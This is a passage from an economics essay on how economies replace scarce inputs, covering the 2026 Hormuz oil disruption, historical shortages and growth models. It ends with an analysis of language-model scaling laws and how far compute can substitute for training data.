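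By the end of March the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, had risen by about 65 per cent. In early April the benchmark for physical cargoes from the North Sea reached a record $144 a barrel. Prices then fell as people began to expect a deal between the United States and Iran, which signed an interim agreement on 17 June. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was slow to recover. MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026) reported 25 commercial crossings on 18 June, the most since April, compared with about 120 a day before the war.

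The agreement soon broke down, and the strait was effectively closed again in early July. According to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August, prices spiked to $105 on 23 July after varying by almost $40 over the previous month.

Exports recovered in the autumn even though the war had not ended. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) attributes this partly to "dark crossings", in which tankers switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack. World supply in October was 2.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), compared with an average of 8 million lower from March to September. The shortfall over those seven months totalled about 1.7 billion barrels. In mid-November Brent still cost about $96 a barrel, roughly a third more than before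 the war.

### What filled the gap

The world was lucky that oil was plentiful when the cut came. In February the IEA had expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026, and 8.2 billion barrels were already in storage. So the first few million barrels a day of lost supply only stopped stocks from growing.

After that, stocks fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day up to early June. Some of this oil came from companies selling at high prices, and some from governments. In March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the most they had ever released, and by May this was adding 2.5 million barrels a day. China had spent months filling its tanks before the war, so it could cut its crude imports by 40 per cent between February and May. This left 4.6 million barrels a day for other buyers.

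Gulf producers exported some of their oil by other routes. Saudi Arabia used its cross-country pipeline to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, to raise exports from that port from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates has a smaller pipeline to a port outside the strait. By early June the country was exporting almost 85 per cent as much as before the war, partly by sending ships along the Omani coast with their signals off.

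Producers elsewhere added less than one might expect at such prices. IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026) reports that output outside the Gulf rose by 2 million barrels a day. Global Trade Review's *Oil market faces further volatility as inventories shrink, IEA says* reports a larger rise of 3.5 million barrels a day in crude exports from countries around the Atlantic, but exports can rise without new production, and some of the US increase came from storage.

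The rest of the adjustment came from people using less oil. Demand was about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast* gives May as the probable low point, with a fall of 5.8 million.

Only some of this was successful substitution. Some drivers bought electric cars or drove less because petrol was expensive, but part of the fall in "demand" is fuel that people wanted, couldn't get and didn't replace. IntelliNews' *IEA calls Middle East oil shock "the largest supply disruption"* describes one such case, a shortage of cooking gas in India, where the closure blocked two thirds of the country's supply of liquefied petroleum gas.

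### The oil shock and the AI boom

*IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its October outlook, expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. Growth in 2025 was 3.5 per cent. The slowdown of 0.4 points in 2026 looks surprisingly small after the war caused the largest oil disruption on record, but companies were also spending enormous amounts on AI that year, which created work for countries that make chips, servers and other equipment.

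In April the IMF's chief economist told AFP, in an interview that RTÉ carried, that the fund had been planning to forecast growth of 3.4 per cent for 2026 before the fighting started. It published 3.1 per cent instead. Both figures included the AI boom, so the 0.3-point difference is roughly how much the IMF then expected the war to reduce growth.

The April forecast assumed a shorter closure than the one that happened, though. In July the IMF lowered its forecast to 3 per cent, assuming the strait would reopen that month. It didn't, but in October the IMF still raised its forecast back to 3.1 per cent. Some of that resilience came from stockpiles, new shipping routes and economies that need less energy than they did in the 1970s. The rest came from AI investment and government support, so the closure probably reduced growth by more than 0.3 points even though the total was unchanged.

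A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Before the war, the world spent a little over 2 per cent of its GDP on crude oil, and at $96 a barrel it would spend about 3 per cent. At the average of these two shares, losing 5 per cent of the world's oil use would directly reduce output by between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Inflation and nervous investors would then add to the loss. The IMF expects consumer prices to rise by 4.7 per cent in 2026, compared with 4.1 per cent in 2025.

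Japan and South Korea each took about 12 per cent of the crude that left the Gulf through the strait. 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a summary of the October outlook in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives expected growth for 2026 as 0.7 per cent in Japan and 3.3 per cent in South Korea. The IMF attributes South Korea's growth to foreign demand for its semiconductors, which partly offset the harm from the war. Japan usually grows slowly, so oil and chips don't explain the whole difference. Still, the oil shock is hardly visible in South Korea's total growth.

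### Who suffered most

The worst losses were in the Gulf itself. IANS reports that the IMF expects output in 2026 to fall by 16.7 per cent in Kuwait, 16 per cent in Iraq, 15.6 per cent in Qatar and 11.3 per cent in Bahrain. These countries had plenty of oil or gas but could not get it to their customers. Saudi Arabia, which has a pipeline to the Red Sea, is expected to shrink by 3.3 per cent, and the Emirates by 3.9 per cent. Oman, whose main ports lie outside the strait, is expected to grow by 4.1 per cent. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that a second route to market was worth more than 10 per cent of GDP to a country in this position.

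Among importers, Asian countries that relied on the Gulf were the most exposed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warned in June that poorer countries would also suffer badly, because people there spend more of their income on fuel and food. According to AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026), the OECD expected world growth to slow to 2.1 per cent in 2026 if the disruption lasted into the following year, and to 2.8 per cent if supplies began to recover by the middle of the year. The IMF's October forecast is for higher growth than either of these.

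World GDP figures barely reflect hardship in poor countries. Families there may have to give up cooking fuel or hot meals, but their spending is such a small part of world GDP that economists can correctly report a mild slowdown.

### Cuba and North Korea after the Soviet Union

In the 1980s the Soviet Union supplied nearly all of Cuba's oil on very generous terms and bought Cuban sugar at well above the world price. That arrangement collapsed between 1989 and 1992. Cuba's oil imports fell by more than half, and its GDP fell by about a third in four years. Buses stopped running, power cuts lasted for much of the day, and adults lost noticeable weight because food was scarce.

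Cubans found substitutes. The government bought more than a million bicycles from China, farmers used oxen instead of tractors, and people in Havana grew vegetables on empty plots. But these substitutes were poor and took a lot of labour. Recovery began around 1994, after the government legalised the use of dollars and allowed farmers to sell some of their produce at market prices.

North Korea did worse. From 1991 Moscow wanted to be paid for its oil in hard currency, which North Korea didn't have, and deliveries shrank to a small fraction of their earlier level. The country still had coal, but coal mines needed electricity for their pumps, power stations needed coal, and the trains that carried the coal ran mostly on electricity. Fertiliser production also fell, which reduced the harvest. Floods in 1995 made things worse, and the famine of the mid-1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands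 of people.

Germans feared this cascade in 2022. It happened in North Korea because almost nobody along the chain could buy the missing item elsewhere. When BASF ran short of German ammonia, it ordered more from abroad. The manager of a North Korean fertiliser plant had no foreign currency, no right to choose another supplier and no prices from which to judge which uses of coal mattered most.

Neither case isolates the effect of losing oil. Cuba also lost its main customer and its imported food, fertiliser and spare parts, while the American embargo closed off the nearest alternative market. North Korea's government had priorities besides feeding people, including its army. An economy that lost only its oil and kept the money to buy replacements would have done better. But the combined losses are still informative, because an economy usually copes with a shortage of one input by using more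 of another.

### What made adjustment possible

High prices made Germans save gas and, in 2026, drew oil out of storage. They also hurt people, so governments are tempted to hold them down. The German payments show that a government can compensate people without removing the reason to save. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann similarly argued in 2026 for temporary help aimed at those most in need. In Cuba and North Korea, the state set most prices and decided who got fuel. Officials could make sure that hospitals got some, but they could not easily find out which factory could manage with a tenth less.

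Trade helped because different countries were short of different things. Germany's 33 points of replacement gas were the largest part of its adjustment, exceeding the combined savings of its households and factories. This kind of help is limited because much of that gas would otherwise have gone to other buyers. In 2026, trade mainly sent the remaining barrels to whoever could pay for them. It still reduced the total damage by putting Saudi pipelines, American refineries and Chinese storage tanks to use, though poor importers benefited less.

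Oil stocks can make up for lost supply only temporarily. At the rate the world was drawing them down in the spring of 2026, the whole emergency release of 400 million barrels would have lasted about three and a half months. By the end of July, total stocks had fallen by 410 million barrels, and the IEA was warning that they were depleting fast. If a second shock of the same size came in 2027, there would be less oil in storage to offset it.

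Stocks give an economy time, and replacing an input gets easier with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker can't convert a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but at least one German firm managed it within months. The time available also depends on the season. Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, so they would have half a year to prepare for winter after a cut-off in April but no time after one in December.

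In the first winter, German households mostly lowered the temperature or heated fewer rooms, which cost nothing and which they could reverse as soon as gas became cheap. Insulating a house or replacing its boiler with a heat pump takes longer and costs a lot, but the savings continue after the crisis.

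## How economies replace a scarce input over years

An economy can save only a limited amount of energy with its existing equipment, and replacing that equipment takes years. Suppose new cars use 30 per cent less petrol than old ones and drivers replace a fifteenth of all cars each year. Petrol use then falls by only 2 per cent in the first year, but by 30 per cent after fifteen years. In Casey's (2017) model of American energy use, a machine's energy needs are fixed once a firm installs it, but the firm can choose a more efficient replacement when the machine wears out. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore much higher over decades than over months.

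Over decades, people can also invent new equipment or find another resource that does the same job. They may fail, and after the 1973 oil shock economists tried to work out what would happen if they did.

### Living off a finite stock

In 1974 the Review of Economic Studies published a special issue on exhaustible resources, with papers by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz. All four studied whether an economy could maintain its consumption forever while depending on a finite resource.

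Dasgupta and Heal showed that, without technical progress, whether production can continue without a finite resource depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the resource and capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. If σ is above 1, production can continue after the resource runs out. If σ is below 1, output per unit of the resource has a ceiling, so a finite stock can support only a finite total output, and annual output must eventually fall towards zero.

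Solow worked out the case in between, where σ is exactly 1 and the production function is:

output = capital^a × resource^b × labour^(1−a−b)

In a competitive economy, a and b are the cost shares of capital and the resource. Solow assumed a constant population, no technical progress and machines that never wear out. Under those assumptions, consumption can stay constant forever if a is greater than b.

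To see why, suppose people invest the same amount every year and use just enough energy to keep output constant. Take shares of 25 per cent for capital and 5 per cent for energy, roughly the historical figures for rich countries. Each time capital doubles, the energy needed per year falls by a factor of 32, because 2 to the power 0.25/0.05 is 32. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the economy uses a sixteenth as much energy during each doubling as during the previous one. Total energy use is therefore finite, even if the process continues forever. If the two shares were equal, each doubling would only halve annual energy use. Every doubling would then use as much energy as the last, and any finite stock would eventually run out.

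Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population. With σ at 1, consumption per person can hold steady if the rate of technical progress is at least the resource's share multiplied by the rate of population growth. For a 5 per cent share and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, technical progress of 0.05 per cent a year would be enough.

A society might still choose not to sustain its consumption. Dasgupta and Heal found that, at σ = 1 and without technical progress, a society that gives even slightly less weight to the welfare of later generations will prefer to let its consumption eventually decline towards zero.

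The outlook is much better if a replacement exists, even an expensive one. In the 1970s William Nordhaus used the term "backstop technology" for a more expensive way to provide the same service from a practically unlimited source. He was thinking of breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn. If oil costs $60 a barrel and a backstop can do the same work for $150, the price of oil cannot stay above $150 for long. Owners who expect buyers to switch to the backstop will also try to sell their oil before then, which holds the price down in the meantime.

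### The objection from physics

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, whose work inspired ecological economics, thought that Solow and Stiglitz had assumed the problem away. Machines and workers turn materials into products, so adding more of either doesn't remove the need for materials. Machines are also made of materials and need energy to run. His former student Herman Daly compared Solow's formula to a recipe that would let a baker make the same cake with only a pinch of flour, provided she had enough cooks and a big enough oven.

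The numbers above support Daly. With those shares, an economy with ten times as much capital could produce the same output with a hundred-thousandth of the energy, which no engineer would believe.

Solow and Stiglitz replied in the journal Ecological Economics in 1997. Solow argued that the most important substitution is between exhaustible and renewable resources, and that the laws of thermodynamics place no practical limit on growth over the periods economists study. Stiglitz said that nobody should take the infinite future in these models literally, because they were meant to help people think about the next fifty or sixty years. In that time, better machines can reduce waste and consumers can move to goods that need fewer materials.

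This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. Solow's condition concerns an infinite horizon, and it depends on the resource becoming almost unnecessary as capital accumulates. If the models cover only the next sixty years, the condition matters less than how far σ rises in that time, which can't be determined from theory alone.

### What Americans did when fuel became expensive

Directed technical change is innovation that shifts towards saving or replacing whichever input has become expensive. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, looked for it in postwar American data.

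They used a CES production function with two inputs, fossil fuel and a mixture of capital and labour, and gave each input its own level of technology. If fuel technology doubles, one barrel does the work that two did before. Nobody can observe this level directly, but in a competitive market it follows from figures that are available:

fuel technology = (output ÷ fuel use) × (fuel's cost share)^(σ/(σ−1))

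The first part is output per unit of fuel. The second part removes the savings firms make with existing technology by replacing expensive fuel with more machines and labour.

Hassler and colleagues estimated the formula's σ by assuming that technology changes gradually. Suppose the price of fuel doubles within a year and its cost share doubles too. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the formula implies that fuel technology has halved, which is far from gradual. At σ = 0.02, it implies a fall of only about 1 per cent. In an early version of the work, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), the σ that best fitted gradual change was 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their later papers use 0.02. Either value means that Americans could hardly replace fuel with anything within a year.

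The resulting series for fuel technology is nearly flat from 1949 to 1973, when fuel was cheap and its use grew in step with output. After the price rose in the 1970s, fuel technology improved quickly and fuel use per person began to fall. Technology for capital and labour tended to improve more slowly when fuel technology was improving faster, as one would expect if both depend on the same researchers.

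This measure is broader than the word "technology" suggests, because it includes everything that raises output per unit of fossil fuel, such as a new nuclear power station or a steelworks moving to another country. But the measure barely changed for more than two decades and then began to change soon after the price rise, which is hard to explain without some response to the price.

Hassler and colleagues then built a model with a fixed number of researchers, who work either on saving fuel or on getting more from capital and labour. When fuel gets scarcer, its cost share goes up and saving 1 per cent of it is worth more, so more researchers work on that. The share stops rising when a little more progress in saving fuel is worth exactly as much as the other progress it displaces. (AI developers who are short of training data have a similar reason to look for methods that need less of it.)

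In the 2019 version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, the share of fossil fuel settles a little below 10 per cent. If researchers in the model did not respond to scarcity, it would rise to 100 per cent. With a constant share, the model economy behaves over decades as if σ were about 1, even though σ is close to 0 in any single year.

Developing ways to save fuel slows growth, because researchers who work on this are not improving anything else. A companion paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), gives the numbers needed to calculate by how much. In the long run, fuel use falls by 1.5 per cent a year, output per unit of fuel rises by 3.4 per cent, and consumption grows by about 1.9 per cent. If fuel were so plentiful that nobody had to save it, consumption would grow by about 2.2 per cent. After a century, that difference of 0.3 percentage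 points a year would leave people about a quarter poorer than they would otherwise have been.

These figures are less certain than the mechanism. In the 2012 version, fuel's long-run share was close to one half and consumption grew slowly. The estimates depend on how much other progress people give up to save fuel. The American evidence on this tradeoff comes mainly from comparing the periods before, during and after the oil crises. Cost shares can also drift for a very long time, as energy's did in Sweden. Stern and Kander (2011) find that the expansion of energy services contributed more to Swedish growth than anything else until the second half of the twentieth century.

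The physical objection applies here too. If output per unit of fuel rises by 3.4 per cent a year, it will be almost thirty times as high in a century, and it can't keep rising at that rate for ever. It wouldn't need to if the economy had a backstop, an energy source that never runs out. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler and colleagues therefore add green energy, which is expensive at first but gradually replaces oil.

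The evidence is more encouraging for switching between kinds of energy than for doing without energy. Papageorgiou (2017) uses data on up to 26 countries from 1995 to 2009 and estimates that σ between clean and dirty energy is around 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. On these estimates, fossil fuel is not essential even if energy is. According to *The environment and directed technical change*, a theoretical paper by Daron Acemoglu and others, temporary taxes and subsidies can be enough to turn research towards clean energy when substitution is this easy. In the paper's model, delaying these policies makes the eventual switch take longer and slows growth during it.

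### British mills without American cotton

In 1860 Britain's largest manufacturing industry, cotton textiles, got 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the Northern navy blockaded the Southern ports. The output of British mills fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked shorter hours. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) studies how inventors reacted.

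India could supply much more cotton, but it was hard to use. The seeds were small and clung to the fibres, and American gins (machines that remove seeds) tended to cut the fibres. The cotton also arrived tightly pressed and full of dirt, some of which traders had added to increase the weight.

Inventors went to work on these problems at once. Before the war, 4 to 6 per cent of the patents in Hanlon's comparison were for gins, for machines that open and beat cotton, or for removing dirt while combing it. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war and was back at 6 per cent by 1867. They roughly tripled relative to patents for other spinning technology. Dobson & Barlow, a machine maker that had apparently never made gins before, went through four gin designs in four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines, which clean and straighten the fibres.

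Some of this clearly worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 per cent of their Indian cotton in 1862 but only 16 to 18 per cent by 1866–68, while waste from other cotton hardly changed. The price of Indian cotton fell relative to American cotton at the start of the war, as one would expect when Indian cotton became relatively abundant. More surprisingly, the relative price had returned to its pre-war level by 1863, although India's share of British imports had risen to 74 per cent in 1862. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but few inventors worked on them, and their relative prices stayed low.

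Here inventors improved the abundant input, whereas in the American fuel data they saved the scarce one. Both fit the theory, because a high price makes it profitable to save a scarce input, while a large supply of another input creates a bigger market for machines that use it. The price effect is stronger when the inputs are complements, and the market-size effect is stronger when they are substitutes. One estimate of σ between the two kinds of cotton is about 2, and Hanlon's is higher but imprecise.

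The British government hardly intervened, and private firms could manage without its help because the job was well defined. They already knew how to make cleaning machines, and they could tell from the fibre whether a new one worked. Simple improvements arrived within a year, but new gins took two or three. Even so, the mills used far less cotton than usual until the war ended.

### Synthetic rubber

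The United States faced a harder problem in early 1942, when Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies and cut off about 90 per cent of America's natural rubber. No other country could grow enough in time, because rubber trees take years to mature. The army needed tyres for its trucks and aircraft, and the stockpile would have lasted about a year at the pre-war rate of use.

Chemists already had a possible substitute for natural rubber. Around 1930, researchers at the German company IG Farben made a rubber from butadiene and styrene, two chemicals that manufacturers can get from oil and coal. Some American companies had rights to the patents or had developed similar materials. But natural rubber was cheaper, so in 1941 the United States made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds.

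The government paid some $700 million for about fifty plants and had private companies run them. The companies agreed to share their patents and research. Officials backed two ways of making butadiene, one from petroleum and one from grain alcohol. Alcohol was more expensive, but the plants that used it were ready sooner. Output of synthetic rubber reached about 230,000 tons in 1943 and more than 750,000 tons in 1944, about as much rubber as the country had used in a year before the war.

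High prices alone would probably not have done this so quickly. A company that built a plant in 1942 risked having to compete with cheap natural rubber as soon as the war ended. The government took on that risk. It also saved rubber by rationing petrol and limiting speeds to 35 miles an hour.

It helped that a tyre has a fairly narrow job. It has to hold air, grip the road and wear slowly, and engineers could test all of this in days or weeks. The new rubber didn't need to match natural rubber in every other way. It overheated in large truck and aircraft tyres, so manufacturers kept using natural rubber for those. Natural rubber still makes up somewhat less than half of the rubber the world uses.

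### Rare earths after China's export restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic, optical and chemical properties. Small amounts of them go into motors, batteries, screens and catalysts. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009, and in July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. By 2011, some of the metals were ten times as expensive and others forty-five times.

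New supply was slow to arrive. The Malaysian government approved an Australian company's local processing plant in 2007, but it didn't start producing until 2013. The main American mine reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt and resumed work only in 2018.

Companies that used rare earths reacted faster. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, used a language model to find patents on ways to use rare earths more efficiently or replace them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage than average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. One Korean company redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet, and its patent application mentioned the price increase.

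Alfaro and colleagues also built a model of world trade to estimate the overall damage. With technology fixed, the restrictions would have reduced GDP outside China by between 0.04 and 0.08 per cent, depending on the region. With innovation, the loss was about a third as large. These estimates aren't independent evidence that innovation mattered so much, because the researchers chose one of the model's parameters to match the patent data. The losses are tiny in both cases, mainly because rare earths are a small share of costs.

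Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ between rare earths and labour ranges from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, far above the near-zero values for fuel. They explain that these are broad industries, in which customers can switch products and some factories need no rare earths. Their estimates are lower for narrower products, such as permanent magnets.

How easy a rare earth is to replace depends on what it is used for. Where a battery contains lanthanum, a manufacturer can switch to a lithium-ion battery, which stores electricity in a different way. An electric car can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but its motor will be about 30 per cent heavier. When screens relied on europium for red, no other known material could replace it, even though this use was very narrow, and a higher price alone could not produce a substitute.

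China lifted its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The surge in patents faded at about the same time, and by 2025 world production and use of these metals had about doubled since 2010. When China introduced much wider controls in 2025, IFP (2025), an American think tank, still described the potential effect on high-tech supply chains as extraordinary. Companies had had enough time to develop alternatives for many uses, but for much of those fifteen years rare earths were too cheap for most of them to do so.

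## How far computing power can stand in for training data

AI developers can train hundreds of small models with different amounts of text and computing power, and measure how well each one predicts new text. This is much closer to a controlled experiment than economists can get with oil. They can't rerun a country's economy with a different amount of oil, so they have to estimate how replaceable it is from prices and patents. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the results of such training runs. A scaling law works as a production function whose output is a better model, so it implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) between data and the inputs that take computing power.

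Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain that the ideal economic evidence would show which datasets each company uses, how its models perform and how much money they make, but no such figures are public. Scaling experiments show how a model's quality depends on data and compute, but they don't measure revenue.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study by the AI company DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside a model. The formula they fitted is:

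loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The loss measures prediction error, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody's writing is perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text.

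Compute doesn't appear in the formula, but training takes about 6 × N × D calculations. A developer who has run out of text can therefore still use more compute by making the model bigger.

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training text, and found that the two should grow at the same rate as compute increases. An earlier scaling law from 2020 had recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

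### The elasticity between parameters and data

The elasticity is easiest to derive when the two exponents, α and β, are equal. One more parameter then reduces the loss by αA/N^(1+α), and one more token reduces it by αB/D^(1+α). Dividing the first by the second gives:

(A/B) × (D/N)^(1+α)

A developer who wants to reach a given loss as cheaply as possible sets this ratio equal to the price of a parameter relative to the price of a token. If parameters become 1 per cent more expensive relative to tokens, D/N has to rise by 1/(1+α) per cent. That percentage is the elasticity of substitution:

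σ = 1/(1+α)

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive this result and apply it to the Chinchilla formula. The formula's exponents differ slightly, at 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, so Hao and Merrill use the average and get a σ of about 0.76. Parameters and data are therefore complements, but far from the fixed proportions of left and right shoes. For comparison, the oil shocks of the 1970s imply a σ of about 0.08 for oil over a few years, and Germany's adjustment in 2022 implies about 0.14 for gas.

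The values for newer models are similar. Hao and Merrill cite exponents between 0.18 and 0.25 for three recent families of language models, which imply a σ of 0.81 to 0.83.

The fact that all of these values are below 1 is only limited evidence that the inputs are complements, because the formula makes σ less than 1 whenever its exponents are positive. The exponents have to be positive if more data and bigger models are to help at all. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* about a similar formula, which they fitted to image-recognition models with data, model size and training steps as the inputs. They remark that computer scientists seem to assume, without saying so, that these inputs are complements. Researchers who use this formula can estimate how far below 1 σ is, but they could not find that the inputs were substitutes.

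### Chinchilla with less text

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

loss = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

At this loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for a perfect predictor. The limited amount of text accounts for two thirds of the avoidable loss, which is the part above E.

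If DeepMind had only half as much text, the data term would rise from 0.163 to 0.198, so the size term would have to fall from 0.083 to 0.049 to keep the loss the same. That takes 4.9 times as many parameters, or about 345 billion. Training would take about 2.5 times as much compute, rather than 4.9 times, because the larger model would process half as much text. Generating each token would also take about 4.9 times as much compute.

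With a quarter of the text, the data term would be 0.241, which leaves 0.006 for the size term. The model would need about 2,200 times as many parameters and 550 times as much compute. Below about 320 billion tokens, or 1/4.4 of the text, the data term alone would exceed the original model's avoidable loss, and no model would be big enough. Going by these constants, Gopher could not have matched Chinchilla at any size, because it was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

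A σ of 0.76 leads to these extreme numbers because data accounts for two thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. German industry got through a gas shortage with a much lower σ because gas was about 1 per cent of German spending. If data's share were also 1 per cent, a big enough model would need only a millionth of the text.

### How much the constants matter

These results depend heavily on the constants, and the published ones had a problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original data were not available, so they worked out the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again.

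They found two errors. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original team later confirmed. One sign of this was that the reported margins of error were so narrow that getting them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The table shows how the example changes with each set of constants. The figures are multiples of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and of its training compute, for the same loss.

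| Constants | Half the text | A quarter of the text | Least text that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 4.9× parameters, 2.5× compute | 2,200× parameters, 550× compute | 1/4.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 3.8× parameters, 1.9× compute | 130× parameters, 33× compute | 1/5.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted again | 2.4× parameters, 1.2× compute | 15× parameters, 3.7× compute | 1/7.4 |

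Rounding alone accounts for the difference between 130 and 2,200. With a quarter of the text, the size term has to make up for almost all of the avoidable loss, so a tiny change in the data term enormously changes the model size needed. With the new constants, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla.

The new exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply a σ of about 0.74, slightly lower than before. Yet text is much easier to replace in the last row of the table, because data now accounts for only 48 per cent of the avoidable loss. So σ alone is a poor summary of how well a developer could cope with a shortage.

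The new constants hardly changed the Chinchilla paper's famous practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Two of the paper's three methods supported that ratio without using the original constants, and the new constants support it too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice. But the advice concerns the best balance between two inputs that a developer can freely buy, and most of the experiments were near that balance. Replacing three quarters of the text with computing power would take a developer far from it, and so far from most of the experiments.

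The formula may also be wrong when a model has very little text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. These were large models with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models with similar compute. Even with the new constants, a quarter of Chinchilla's text would require 15 times as many parameters, about a trillion, with a third of a token for each. That ratio is in the range where the formula is known to fail and where real models did worse than it predicts.

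More recent work suggests why. In the Chinchilla formula, halving the text raises a small model's loss by as much as a large one's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that a shortage of text raises the loss of bigger models more. They propose a formula in which model size and data interact, and it fits their results much better. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) also includes this interaction. On one large set of training runs, it had less than half the error of Chinchilla's when predicting the effect of more data, although the two formulas were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions. If bigger models benefit more from extra text, σ is probably lower than 0.76.

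### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula applies to training in which every token is new to the model. When text is scarce, the simplest way to use more compute is to train on the same text several times. Developers of large language models used to avoid this, although Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia about three and a half times.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much training on the same text more than once helps. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for one pass over 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size for four passes over a quarter of that text. Both runs used the same amount of compute, and the second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher.

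In the worked example, which uses published constants, a model trained once on a quarter of Chinchilla's text would have a loss 4 per cent higher than Chinchilla's. Closing that gap by adding parameters would take 2,200 times as many. Training on the same text four times would close most of the gap, with the same number of parameters and the same compute as Chinchilla.

Rereading becomes less useful each time. Muennighoff and colleagues replace the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

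effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the amount of unique text, and R is the number of times training repeats it after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7U of unique text, and sixteen passes (R = 15) about 10.5U. The total cannot exceed 16U, however long training continues.

They also found that extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes over the data. When text is limited, a developer should therefore put more of any additional compute into repeated passes than into a larger model. In a test with 25 billion tokens, a model sized this way had 27 per cent fewer parameters than one sized by the Chinchilla formula, and reached a lower loss.

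### Getting more out of each pass

Rereading usually stops helping because the model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text. Its loss on new text then rises. Muennighoff and colleagues left this possibility out of their formula, but suggested that better training methods might prevent it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute. With standard methods, more compute soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when they chose the best number of passes through the data for each.

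The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero throughout training, so that the model retains only the connections that the text repeatedly supports. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss always fell as the number of parameters grew, approaching a limit of 3.43.

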